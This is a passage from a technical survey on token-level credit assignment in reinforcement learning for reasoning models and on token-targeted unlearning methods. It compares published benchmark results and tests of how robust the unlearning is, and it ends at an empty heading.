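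Wang, Yu and colleagues think discarding tokens improves the larger models by keeping them exploring, since overall entropy stayed higher during training. The 32B model's responses also became 24% longer. The gain may therefore come from more varied and longer reasoning as well as from giving credit to the right tokens. Each AIME test has just 30 problems, so even the 7.7-point gain on the 2024 test is little more than two problems.

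### Uncertain does not mean decisive

Entropy can be high at a position where the choice of token doesn't matter. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus", the entropy is 0.69 nats, which would put that position in the top fifth by entropy.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, examined how many uncertain tokens help plan a solution. They took phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the most uncertain 30% of tokens, but fewer than 10% of the uncertain tokens were planning tokens. Many of the other uncertain tokens affected only the phrasing or the details of a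 calculation.

This makes entropy a poor guide to whether a particular token is decisive. But 10% or more of uncertain tokens could still be decisive, because the list of phrases covers only common ways of planning, and a wrong digit can ruin a solution without being part of any plan. Wang, Xu and colleagues find that models often have to master such low-level steps before better planning helps.

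HICRA adds 20% of the absolute advantage to each planning token. Planning tokens are therefore reinforced 1.2 times as strongly as usual in a successful response and penalized only 0.8 times as strongly in a failed one. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 68.5% with GRPO to 73.1% with HICRA for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and from 24.9% to 31.0% for the 4B base model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell slightly, from 8.9% to 8.3%. The extra credit is always positive, so HICRA also encourages planning phrases that make no difference to the answer. Some of the gain may come from the model using more planning phrases.

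Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, measured decisiveness more directly. Their "forking value" is the variance in the probability of a correct answer across the possible next tokens. Like harm information, it adds up over a response, on average, to the variance of the final reward. It is also the product of two quantities:

forking value = C × κ

C is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. κ is half the average squared gap in the probability of success between two differing draws, so it measures how much the difference matters. For an even choice between two tokens that lead to success 60% and 40% of the time, C is 0.5, κ is 0.02 and the forking value is 0.01. For an even choice between "so" and "thus", κ would normally be close to zero.

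C is easy to compute from the model's predictions, but estimating κ requires generating many continuations from the same point. Zhao, Xie and colleagues estimated κ for Qwen3-8B-Base and ranked the tokens in each response from most to least uncertain. C halved with every 11% of the ranking in correct responses and every 15.5% in wrong ones. κ was roughly constant, except in the top 0.25% of tokens, where it was about six times as high. If κ were constant throughout, the most uncertain fifth of tokens would contain about 71% of the total forking value in correct responses and 60% in wrong ones.

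Entropy is therefore a reasonable guide on average, mainly because the model could easily have chosen differently at an uncertain position. A different choice there usually has no greater consequences than one elsewhere. But tokens with the same rank can differ widely in κ, and entropy can't distinguish choices that change the course of an argument from choices between synonyms.

CreditFilter gives each token a weight that falls smoothly with its rank. Over three runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, it beat DAPO by 10.5 points on AIME 2024 and 9.1 points on AIME 2025. In one of those runs, it also beat training on the most uncertain fifth of tokens by 4 to 5 points. Part of the gain comes from a change separate from the token weights. The method also trains less on correct answers to problems that the model usually solves, and removing this change lowered scores by 3 to 8 points.

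### Exchanging tokens between models

*Sparse but Critical*, a paper from the Qwen team, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions, one trained with the SimpleRL recipe and the other with DAPO. The trained models' predictions matched the base model's at most positions. To test whether the remaining positions account for the improvement, the team paired the base model with a trained version, let one model write a solution, and compared both models' predictions at every step. Where the predictions differed by more than a set amount, the other model chose the next token, and then the first model continued.

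The table shows the average number of tokens per response that had to change for the base model to roughly match the trained one, and for the trained model to fall to about the base model's level or below.

| Test and training | Base accuracy | Trained accuracy | Trained tokens added to base output | Base tokens added to trained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2% | 25.5% | 38 (3.9%) | 29 (5.0%) |
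| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8.2% | 44.8% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3% | 12.7% | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5.0% | 32.0% | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

Much of the trained models' ability therefore depends on a small share of their token choices. Even at positions where the trained and base models clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Many of the exchanged tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader but led to different solutions.

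The trained model has to make a prediction at every position to determine where to correct the base model. The base model therefore has expert supervision throughout, even though it is corrected only sometimes, so it would be too strong to say that it could solve these problems with a few hints.

In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team compared ways of choosing which of the base model's tokens to replace. The best rule replaced tokens that training had made much less likely, and it matched the trained model after replacing only about 10% of tokens. Choosing positions by the divergence between the models required more replacements, and choosing by entropy required more still. Random replacement improved accuracy much more slowly. The weaker result for entropy is another sign that uncertainty alone is an imprecise way to find the important tokens.

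### Gradients on unlikely tokens

The same paper explains the sparse changes by the gradients. For a token with probability p and weight w, the absolute gradients on all the logits add up to

2|w| × (1 − p)

The 1 − p rule from SFT also applies here, scaled by the token's weight. Unlikely tokens are rare in the model's responses, but they accounted for most of the total gradient in the training step that the team examined.

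This explanation is closely related to the one based on entropy. The average of 1 − p over the tokens a model might choose at one position equals C, the chance that two draws differ. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) also found that uncertain positions in two small Qwen models tended to hold low-probability tokens. Training on all tokens therefore already concentrates on the uncertain ones, and discarding the rest removes mostly small gradients. This may be why discarding them made so little difference to Qwen3-8B.

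A large gradient doesn't guarantee a lasting change, because updates to choices that don't affect the reward should cancel out over time. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) similarly treats entropy as a limit on how much credit a position can receive, not as an estimate of how much it should receive.

To test whether unlikely tokens are necessary, the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO but stopped it from sampling them. Even a mild filter, which kept the most likely tokens covering 95% of the probability, substantially reduced final performance. The team takes this as causal evidence for the gradient explanation. But the filter also prevented the model from trying unusual steps, so the drop might come from poorer exploration.

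### Few changed outputs and few changed weights

Separate research finds that reinforcement learning also changes few of a model's weights. This is a different kind of sparsity, because changing one weight can affect predictions at every position, and small changes to all the weights can leave most predictions nearly the same.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT had changed most of them. The changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the network. When the researchers repeated the training on only those weights, they got almost the same model. They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would write anyway.

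Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with only about two to three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest visible change at roughly 1/256 of a weight's size, or about 0.002 for a weight of 0.5. If each training step moves that weight by 0.000001, the stored value changes only after about 2,000 steps in the same direction.

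Using a more careful comparison, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that between 36% and 92% of weights looked unchanged after reinforcement learning. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Rounding explains only part of the sparsity, because training keeps more precise running totals, and different runs from the same base model tended to change the same weights. The researchers conclude that the base model's structure steers the larger updates toward particular regions, while rounding hides the smaller ones elsewhere.

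CreditFilter's updates changed the model's predictions up to 2.3 times as much as uniform updates did, measured by KL divergence, without moving the weights any further.

### Is a gain carried by few tokens shallow?

DAPO raised the 32B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8.2% to 44.8%, a large change in ability. A change is shallow in the sense used here only if it fails under small disturbances, so depending on a minority of tokens doesn't by itself make this change shallow.

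There are also two reasons to expect reasoning gains to be sturdier than simple refusals. First, the trained models differed substantially from the base model throughout a response, although the differences were largest on average at the start. Accuracy rose gradually as the base model received more of the trained model's tokens, with no sudden jump after the first few. Second, reasoning training covers more situations, because a model learning to reason often makes mistakes in its own samples and gets a reward if it recovers. A model that always refuses at once never practices recovering from a harmful start.

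One of the token-exchange experiments is close to a prefilling test. The base model chose only the first few tokens on which the two models disagreed, and the trained model then finished the solution alone. Accuracy dropped noticeably and kept falling as more tokens were exchanged, so the trained model doesn't fully recover from the base model's early choices. But the test is harsher than changing a few random words, because it changes the tokens on which the models differed most. A real prefilling test would give both models the same flawed beginning and compare how often each still reached the right answer.

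The main experiments on entropy selection, HICRA and CreditFilter measure benchmark accuracy, without supplied openings, reworded problems or further training on other data. Wang, Yu and colleagues did test their 32B model on programming after training it on mathematics. The versions trained on only the most uncertain 10% or 20% of tokens did better than the one trained on all tokens. This is evidence that what a model learns from a small share of tokens can transfer to a new subject, but it doesn't show whether the model could handle a misleading version of a familiar problem.

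Studies outside this line of work come closer to testing robustness. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) notes that RLVR rewards only the final answer, so the objective doesn't favor reasoning that holds up when something changes. Its method adds a reward for reasoning that another model can use. On one set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers from 61.7% to 67.5%. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tests vision-language models at different stages of reinforcement learning on prompts with misleading context. However, it studies the effect of the training as a whole, not the effect of concentrating it on particular tokens.

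The closest thing to a test that alters the weights is in *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which merged pairs of 7B models by combining their weights and tested the results on grade-school mathematics. Every standard merging method produced RLVR models that did worse than the average of their two originals, while merging improved the SFT models. Wu and colleagues also found that the updates from separate RLVR runs pointed in almost unrelated directions. This is compatible with Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' finding that such runs tend to change the same weights, because they can change those weights in different ways.

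The result suggests that reasoning gains from RLVR may be easily lost when a model's weights change, but merging is a large and unusual change. Simple averaging halves each model's update and adds half of another model's. The SFT models also started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve.

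## Unlearning aimed at the informative words

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private facts, copyrighted text or dangerous technical details, without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the data to be forgotten (the forget set) but still knows everything in the data to be kept (the retain set). Most methods fine-tune the model with a loss that makes the forget set's text less likely. Only some words in that text contain the unwanted information, so several groups have tried to aim the loss at those words.

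### Two losses for forgetting

Gradient ascent is SFT in reverse. For a text of n tokens from the forget set, training minimizes

gradient ascent loss = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

which gives every token a weight of −1. By the 1 − p rule, it therefore pushes hardest on words that the model has already forgotten, and its loss has no minimum at which it would stop.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which DOOR also uses to penalize harmful answers, adds a brake:

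NPO loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × R(y))

R(y) is again the change in the text's log-probability since training began. All the tokens share one weight, which shrinks as it does in DOOR, so NPO limits how much the model forgets but doesn't target particular words.

Suppose the forget set contains this sentence about an invented novelist, with the names and the date marked:

**Ilka Torvenius** was born in **Turku** in **March 1961**.

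The unmarked words would fit almost any biography. Making "in" 1,000 times less likely after "born" lowers the gradient ascent loss by 6.9, as much as making "Turku" 1,000 times less likely. But the parameters that predict "in" here also predict it in every other biography, so making it less likely also makes the model worse at ordinary sentences.

*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC news articles. Used alone, both methods removed the forgotten articles, but the score on questions about the other articles fell from 0.55 to zero, and the models often gave empty answers. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) reports a similar collapse in language quality for both methods under an adversarial prompt on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Most methods therefore add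 a second loss on the retain set, either ordinary SFT or a penalty for KL divergence from the original model.

### Choosing the words

*Selective Forgetting* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents an early selective method that finds sensitive passages by their token probabilities or by having a language model annotate them. The table applies two later rules to part of the example sentence, using invented probabilities. It treats "Turku" as two tokens, and the entropy weights average 1 over the five tokens shown.

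| Token | Probability, model trained on everything | Probability, model trained on retain set | Difference | Entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Tur | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| ku | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| March | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 1961 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.82 |

Wan and colleagues' method, Selective Unlearning, chooses which tokens to unlearn by comparing two assistant models. In most set-ups, one assistant trains on all the data and the other on the retain set alone. The method selects a token if the assistants' probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold, which was 0.8 or 0.9 in the final runs. The assistants can be language models or simple n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it and take up only about 20 megabytes.

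With a threshold of 0.9, this rule selects "Tur" and "1961". It misses "March", which even an uninformed model guesses correctly about one time in twelve, and "ku", which is easy to guess after "Tur". To remove the whole phrase, Selective Unlearning applies the loss to each selected token and the two tokens on each side of it (a 5-gram). Wan and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this helped.

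The wider selection also includes ordinary words again. In the example, it covers eight of the sentence's eleven tokens, including "born" and both uses of "in", so in short sentences it can come close to uniform unlearning. The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. When its loop reaches a token that was added only by the window, it drops that token again, so the window extends backward but not forward and would still miss "ku".

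Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, need no assistants. Their entropy-guided weighting multiplies each token's term in the gradient ascent loss by

wₜ = n × Hₜ / (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ)

where Hₜ is the entropy of the model's own next-token distribution. The idea is that function words are easy to predict, while names and facts have plausible alternatives. A model that has memorized a fact is also quite sure of it, but the weights depend only on relative uncertainty. In the table, "1961" still gets four times the weight of "in".

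But later parts of a word get very little weight. In one of Koh and colleagues' examples, the heavy weights fall on "Wait" and "Opt", the beginnings of "Waiter/Waitress" and "Optometrist". Training therefore does little to stop the model from finishing the word once someone supplies its beginning, which resembles a refusal only one token deep. This hardly matters for "Optometrist", which any model could complete, but it might matter for an unusual name.

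TokenUnlearn, from Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, masks the nouns in the question and measures how much this changes the log-probability of each answer token:

Δₜ = |log P(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | masked question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)|

The method rescales Δₜ and the entropy to run from 0 to 1, scores each token as 0.7 times Δₜ plus 0.3 times the entropy, and applies the loss only to the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. A softer version keeps all the tokens but gives the highest-scoring ones up to about seven times the weight of the lowest.

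Masking the name in the question could pick the wrong words when the answer repeats that name. "Ilka Torvenius" would score highly in the answer because it is very hard to predict without the name in the question. But the answer itself isn't masked, so the name still appears before "Turku", which may be almost as predictable as before.

Wu and Zhou also give a theoretical reason to select tokens. They divide the gradient into signal, which removes the targeted knowledge, and noise, which disturbs everything else. They assume that the average gradient from a fact-stating token is all signal and the average gradient from any other token is all noise. Under this assumption, dropping the other tokens improves the ratio of signal to noise. Training on a fifth of the tokens lowers their upper bound on the noise by 80%, but it does so whichever tokens are chosen. The benefit of selection therefore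 comes from keeping the signal, which depends on choosing the right tokens and on the assumption being true. Such a clean division seems unlikely because every token's prediction uses the same parameters.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define the right tokens by what forgetting them would cost. Each token has a retain conflict:

κₜ = minimum over all parameters of (extra loss on the retain set + remaining forget loss on token t)

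"Turku" has low conflict in this sentence because a model could forget it and still describe everyone else correctly. Suppressing "in" after "born" would damage other biographies, so that token has high conflict. Computing κₜ exactly would take a separate optimization for every token, so the method trains a small scorer that takes the model's hidden state at each token and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternates between updating the model and the scorer. A penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen level, because otherwise the scorer could give every token a weight of zero.

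They prove that an idealized version finds exactly the right tokens if it selects the correct number of them and if forgetting all the fact-stating tokens together does less damage than forgetting any single ordinary one. The second condition might fail for a very flexible model, which could learn to avoid "in" only in sentences about Ilka Torvenius without getting worse at other biographies.

The learned weights ranked a labeled fact token above another token from the same answer about 75% of the time, compared with 67% to 68% for entropy and 50% for guessing. These figures depend heavily on the labels. Entropy scored at least 72% with the labels Koh and colleagues used in their main test, but only 58% when they had a fine-tuned model pick out the informative words.

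### Selective and uniform unlearning compared

The table gives scores out of 100 before unlearning, after uniform unlearning and after selective unlearning. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and MMLU measures other knowledge. RWKU tests knowledge of real public figures. Uniform unlearning uses gradient ascent except where the table lists NPO, and every run also includes a loss on the retain set. Scores are comparable only within a row.

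| Method | Test | Forgotten knowledge (lower is better) | Other knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Unlearning, n-gram | MUSE-News | 64 → 0 → 1 | 55 → 17 → 20 |
| Entropy weighting | WMDP biology, StableLM Zephyr 3B | 53.0 → 39.8 → 36.5 | 45.0 → 35.1 → 35.2 |
| TokenUnlearn | TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 81.2 → 16.3 → 7.2 | 83.6 → 41.8 → 63.0 |
| TokenUnlearn, NPO | TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 81.2 → 21.4 → 8.2 | 83.6 → 47.1 → 65.8 |
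| TokenUnlearn, NPO | WMDP biology, Qwen3-8B | 75.9 → 42.6 → 40.8 | 66.3 → 57.1 → 61.6 |
| Learned weights | TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 → 60.0 → 4.8 | 67.8 → 56.1 → 65.4 |
| Learned weights | RWKU, Phi-3-mini | 84.8 → 15.3 → 15.8 | 65.8 → 41.6 → 50.9 |

The retain loss accounts for most of Selective Unlearning's large advantage over plain gradient ascent, which preserved none of the other knowledge on MUSE-News. Choosing tokens added only three points. MMLU accuracy was 26% with the n-gram version and 21% with uniform unlearning, while guessing would give 25%. On TOFU, choosing tokens raised the retain-set score from 0.39 to 0.44 but lowered the score for real-world facts from 0.73 to 0.62.

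Koh and colleagues tuned every method on WMDP to roughly the same MMLU accuracy, about ten points below the original model's. At that accuracy, entropy weighting removed slightly more knowledge of biology than uniform NPO, which scored 37.3%. On TOFU, they tested whether the unlearned model's outputs were statistically distinguishable from those of a model trained without the forget set. When the forget set covered a tenth of the authors, entropy weighting and NPO both passed on Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and gradient ascent failed. Entropy weighting also reduced general performance less than NPO did, by 3.5% compared with 6.6% on the smaller model. On Llama-2-7B, only NPO passed.

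On TOFU, TokenUnlearn's models forgot more of the targeted facts than uniformly unlearned models and retained more of their other knowledge. Selecting a fifth of the tokens without rescaling also cuts the total weight by 80%, so the models might retain more simply because the forgetting loss is weaker. A weaker loss wouldn't explain why they also forget more, but a uniform run with a smaller loss would be a useful control. Of the shares of tokens tested, a fifth worked best. Selecting only a tenth left more of the targeted facts in place, and selecting 60% gave results close to uniform unlearning.

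The learned weights work well only when the forget set is reasonably large. When the 1-billion-parameter model had to forget only 1% of the TOFU authors, the learned weights reduced its score on the forgotten facts by 41.7%. DPO, with a substitute answer as the preferred response, reduced it by 80.6%.

### The same methods on reworded questions

The scores for learned weights in the table come from reworded questions. Yüce and colleagues generate paraphrases of each question and ask each one both directly and after a few unrelated questions and answers from the retain set. A judge model, which agreed with human labels about 96% of the time, scores the replies. For questions in the forget set, only the most revealing reply counts.

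They also measure extraction strength, which is close to a prefilling test. They give the model longer and longer openings of the correct answer until it completes the rest word for word. The score is 100 if the model needs no opening and zero if no opening works.

They tested several rival methods the same way, training Llama-3.2-1B to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors. The "labeled" rows put all the weight on tokens already marked as stating the fact. The bounded loss is a version of gradient ascent that weakens as a token becomes less likely.

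| Tokens | Forgetting loss | Extraction strength (70.6 before) | Drop on reworded forgotten facts (higher is better) | Drop on retain set (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gradient ascent | 10.7 | 37.8% | 13.0% |
| All | NPO | 10.3 | 56.0% | 1.4% |
| Selective Unlearning, LLM assistants | Gradient ascent | 19.0 | 31.3% | 4.1% |
| Selective Unlearning, n-gram | Gradient ascent | 7.4 | 55.4% | 15.8% |
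| Entropy weighting | Gradient ascent | 10.8 | 48.7% | 9.3% |
| Labeled | Gradient ascent | – | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| All | Bounded | 6.2 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Labeled | Bounded | – | 90.2% | 3.9% |
| Learned weights | Bounded | 3.5 | 84.4% | 6.3% |

Extraction strength overstates forgetting for most methods. Entropy weighting reduced extraction strength by 85%, but the score on reworded questions fell by less than half. One reason is that extraction strength requires an exact match, so a single wrong word at the end of an answer gives a score of zero. A method that targets those words can therefore score well even if the model retains the fact.

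Choosing the right tokens was not enough with gradient ascent. Even with labeled tokens, it did worse than uniform NPO in both of the last two columns. The way gradient ascent distributes its push probably explains this, since it does least to the facts that the model still remembers firmly. In its simplest form, the bounded loss for each token is

p^β × log p

which is lowest at p = e^(−1/β), so training has no reason to push the token's probability below that level.

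Once the loss had this brake, moving the weight from all tokens to the labeled ones raised the drop on reworded forgotten facts from 50.0% to 90.2% and more than halved the damage to the retain set. This is the best evidence so far that concentrating the training signal can make a change more robust to rewording. Token weights had a much smaller effect on refusals, perhaps because refusal training has to generalize to harmful requests it never covered, while unlearning removes a fixed list of facts.

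Each evaluation is a single run, and the comparison comes from the group that proposed the learned weights, although that group tuned most of the rival methods carefully. The comparison also conflicts with Koh and colleagues' results, in which entropy weighting did better than NPO on the same split with a model of the same size. The two groups tuned and tested their models differently, and Koh and colleagues did not use reworded questions.

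### Does a fact sit in the words that state it?

The success of the labeled tokens suggests that the assumption behind all these methods is at least partly true. If knowing Ilka Torvenius's birthplace were unrelated to predicting "Turku", suppressing that word in one sentence would not make the model fail on paraphrases.

But predicting a word correctly doesn't always take knowledge of the fact. Koh and colleagues found that a Llama-3.2-1B model trained on the forget set gave the informative tokens an average probability of 0.957. A model never trained on those facts still gave them 0.415, because the question and the earlier words of the answer narrow down the possibilities. Unlearning should therefore leave the probability well above zero. Entropy weighting also ended at 0.415, while uniform gradient ascent ended at 0.578. This is a good result for entropy weighting, though an average over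 the original wording doesn't show how the model would answer a different question.

When Wan and colleagues asked models about facts forgotten through Selective Unlearning, some of the replies were strings such as "said said said" or a long row of the letter S. A model that had never learned the facts would normally give a fluent wrong answer, so these replies show that someone has tampered with the model's knowledge of the topic.

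A model can also reveal the same fact through different words. Training it to suppress "Turku" after "was born in" does not directly train it to withhold the novelist's name when asked "Which novelist was born in Turku in March 1961?" A reversed question like this is a harder test of unlearning than a paraphrase that keeps the same answer.

Methods that change a model's hidden states avoid some of these problems, since many wordings of a question may pass through similar states. One of them, RMU, pushes the states associated with the forget set toward a random direction, without selecting any words. In Yüce and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the score on reworded forgotten facts by 87.2% and the score on the retain set by only 1.3%, compared with 95.2% and 3.5% for the learned weights. *TULIP* (2026) reports that forgetting with NPO got sharply worse on TOFU's rephrased questions,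 while its own method, which changes the states from which the answer can be read, remained effective. But changes to hidden states can also be narrow. The TULIP method became less robust when the model's weights were rounded to 4 bits, probably because its update acts in a single direction.

### Which methods faced a harder test

Of the four methods for choosing tokens, only the learned weights were tested on deliberately reworded questions in their own paper. Selective Unlearning had a similar test, since it was trained on the MUSE-News articles themselves and then tested on questions about them. But both it and uniform gradient ascent scored near zero on those questions, so the test can't distinguish the two methods.

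Wu and Zhou, as well as Yüce and colleagues, report extraction strength, which is a partial prefilling test. TokenUnlearn's TOFU scores in the first comparison are extraction strengths, so the improvement from 16.3 to 7.2 on Llama-2-7B may not carry over to new wordings. A similar measure in MUSE-News gives the model the start of a news article and scores how closely its continuation matches the original. Selective Unlearning lowered that score from 0.56 to between 0.02 and 0.03. Koh and colleagues report no prefilling test.

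None of the four papers includes a retraining test. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that concentrating unlearning on a few tokens may leave traces of the knowledge that further training could bring back. Uniform unlearning can also be undone. *RepSelect* (2026) found that retraining almost completely reversed NPO, a uniform method, on Llama-3.1-8B.

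## Whether unlearned facts come back

Researchers have tested uniform unlearning much more rigorously than unlearning aimed at chosen words. Yüce and colleagues compared several targeted methods on paraphrased questions, but nearly all the evidence from other question formats, other languages, retraining and openings supplied to the model comes from uniform methods such as gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. These results are still relevant to the choice of tokens, because several of them depend on which tokens the training happened to suppress.

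### The same fact in another format

A model that has unlearned when Stephen King was born should fail to answer the question in any format. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this with the ORT benchmark. It covers facts about 200 famous people that the models learned in their original training, and it uses four formats: a direct question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a direct question that the model must answer one character at a time. The blanks and the multiple-choice questions test the same knowledge as each other, as do the two kinds of direct question.

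Rejection tuning and DPO use question-and-answer pairs to teach the model to decline, for example by saying "I don't know". Gradient ascent and NPO make plain text about the person less likely. The table shows how much each method lowered the probability of the correct answer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figures in brackets are for questions about other people, where a good method would change nothing.

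| Method | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58% (48%) | 34% (29%) | 6% (5%) | 19% (14%) |
| DPO | 49% (33%) | 27% (20%) | 4% (1%) | 12% (6%) |
| Gradient ascent | 42% (8%) | 49% (21%) | 20% (8%) | 15% (4%) |
| NPO | 47% (6%) | 53% (21%) | 20% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
| Concept redirection | 71% (3%) | 60% (8%) | 24% (3%) | 29% (2%) |

Rejection tuning worked best on direct questions, the format used in training, and hardly at all on multiple choice. It made correct answers about the targeted people 58% less likely, but it also made correct answers about other people 48% less likely, so the model had mostly learned to decline direct questions.

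The effect of gradient ascent carried over from plain text to direct questions and blanks, but it dropped from 49% on blanks to 20% on multiple choice. Both formats test the same facts, but the answers are different tokens. Training lowered the probability of "1947" in text about King, but it did not target "A", the label of the 1947 option. If training had erased the year, the model would have to guess the letter, but if it had only taught the model to avoid writing "1947", the model could still choose "A". The drop therefore suggests that training suppressed certain tokens and left much of the knowledge in place.

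Multiple choice exaggerates the gap somewhat. If each question has four options, a model that guesses still gives the right one a probability of 25% on average, so its probability could fall by at most about 65% from the original 71%. Gradient ascent produced nearly a third of that drop. The question also displays the right answer, and recognizing a half-forgotten fact is easier than recalling it. Having the model spell out the answer avoids both problems, and there was still a gap. Gradient ascent lowered the right answer's probability by 42% when the model answered a direct question normally, but by only 15% when it had to spell it out, which takes different tokens.

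On Mistral-7B, gradient ascent and NPO lowered the probability of multiple-choice answers by only 3% to 4%. They made spelled answers 55% and 80% less likely, respectively, but they also made spelled answers about other people 42% and 72% less likely, so the training had mainly damaged the model's spelling.

Ye and colleagues propose changing how the model represents the person instead of suppressing words. When a model reads a name, its early layers build up a hidden state for that person at the last token of the name, and later layers use this state to retrieve facts. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection, makes the state for Stephen King resemble the state for someone else, such as Donald Trump. It changes one weight matrix in one layer so that the activation typical of King's name produces

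new output = old output + (h_other − h_King)

where h is the average hidden state for each name. The method restricts the change to directions that hardly affect the activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. It needs no training, and each edit takes seconds.

On Llama-3, this method lowered the probability of correct answers more than any other in every format, and it usually disturbed other knowledge least. But its effect also depended on the form of the question, falling from 71% on direct questions to 24% on multiple choice, where it was barely better than gradient ascent. It leaves the facts about King in the weights and only stops the model from reaching them through his name, so a question that describes him without naming him might still retrieve them.

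### Other languages and other phrasings

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built a much larger rewording test, with 174 combinations of language and script and 25 kinds of paraphrase. They fine-tuned models on facts in one language, unlearned some of those facts in the same language, and then asked about them in the others. They measured removal against a model that never saw the forget set:

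removal = (P_trained − P_unlearned) / (P_trained − P_never)

P is the average probability each model assigns to the correct answer, so 100% removal means that the unlearned model matches one that never learned the facts. To compare methods fairly, they stopped each run once removal reached 95% in the training language.

The table shows average removal for three methods, none of which selects tokens. SimNPO is a version of NPO without a reference model, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

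| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the training language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Knowledge left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

With SimNPO and RMU, more of the knowledge remained when both the question and the answer were translated than when only the question was. This fits the idea that unlearning suppresses particular answer tokens. GradDiff's forgetting carried over to more languages, but an average above 100% means that it made the answers less likely than in a model that never learned them, so some of this effect may be general damage. RMU did worst, although it had held up well on English paraphrases in the tests by Yüce and colleagues.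 Acting on hidden states, as RMU does, evidently doesn't guarantee that forgetting extends to every wording.

But answer tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the suppression can also depend on how the question is written. In one example, Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet to make a model unlearn which genre an author mainly writes in. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own script, even though the answer was in the same script both times.

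Unlearning in every language at once, the obvious fix, did more damage to other knowledge. Skow and colleagues therefore developed COVER, which chooses a few languages for unlearning based on how closely the model's hidden states match across translations. On new forget sets, it left 8% to 27% less knowledge in the languages not used for unlearning than an average choice of three languages did, a modest gain. When the models wrote out their answers in six languages, including the three used for unlearning, about a quarter of the answers still gave the forgotten fact in full.

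How a model learned a fact also affects how well it can unlearn that fact. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts, with either one or several descriptions of each. They then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or with task vectors, which subtract the weight change that comes from overtraining on the forget text. Neither method selects which tokens to train on. When tested on new phrasings, models that had learned from several descriptions unlearned at least as well as those that had learned from one in 44 of 48 comparisons.

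Half of these comparisons use a measure that favors models that knew the facts better at the start, as the models trained on several descriptions did. In the other half, which correct for this, learning from several descriptions was at least as good in about four fifths of cases, but the average gain was only about 0.03. On this scale, 0.5 means that targeted and other knowledge fade equally fast, and 1 is perfect. A plausible reason for the gain is that a model stores a fact learned from several descriptions in a form shared across phrasings, so suppressing one phrasing weakens the others.

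Separating the facts had a larger effect. Most scores for forgetting only some of the facts about a person were close to 0.5 when the training paragraphs interwove all of them. The scores rose by 0.09 to 0.14 when each paragraph listed the same facts in separate sentences.

### Supplying the start of the answer

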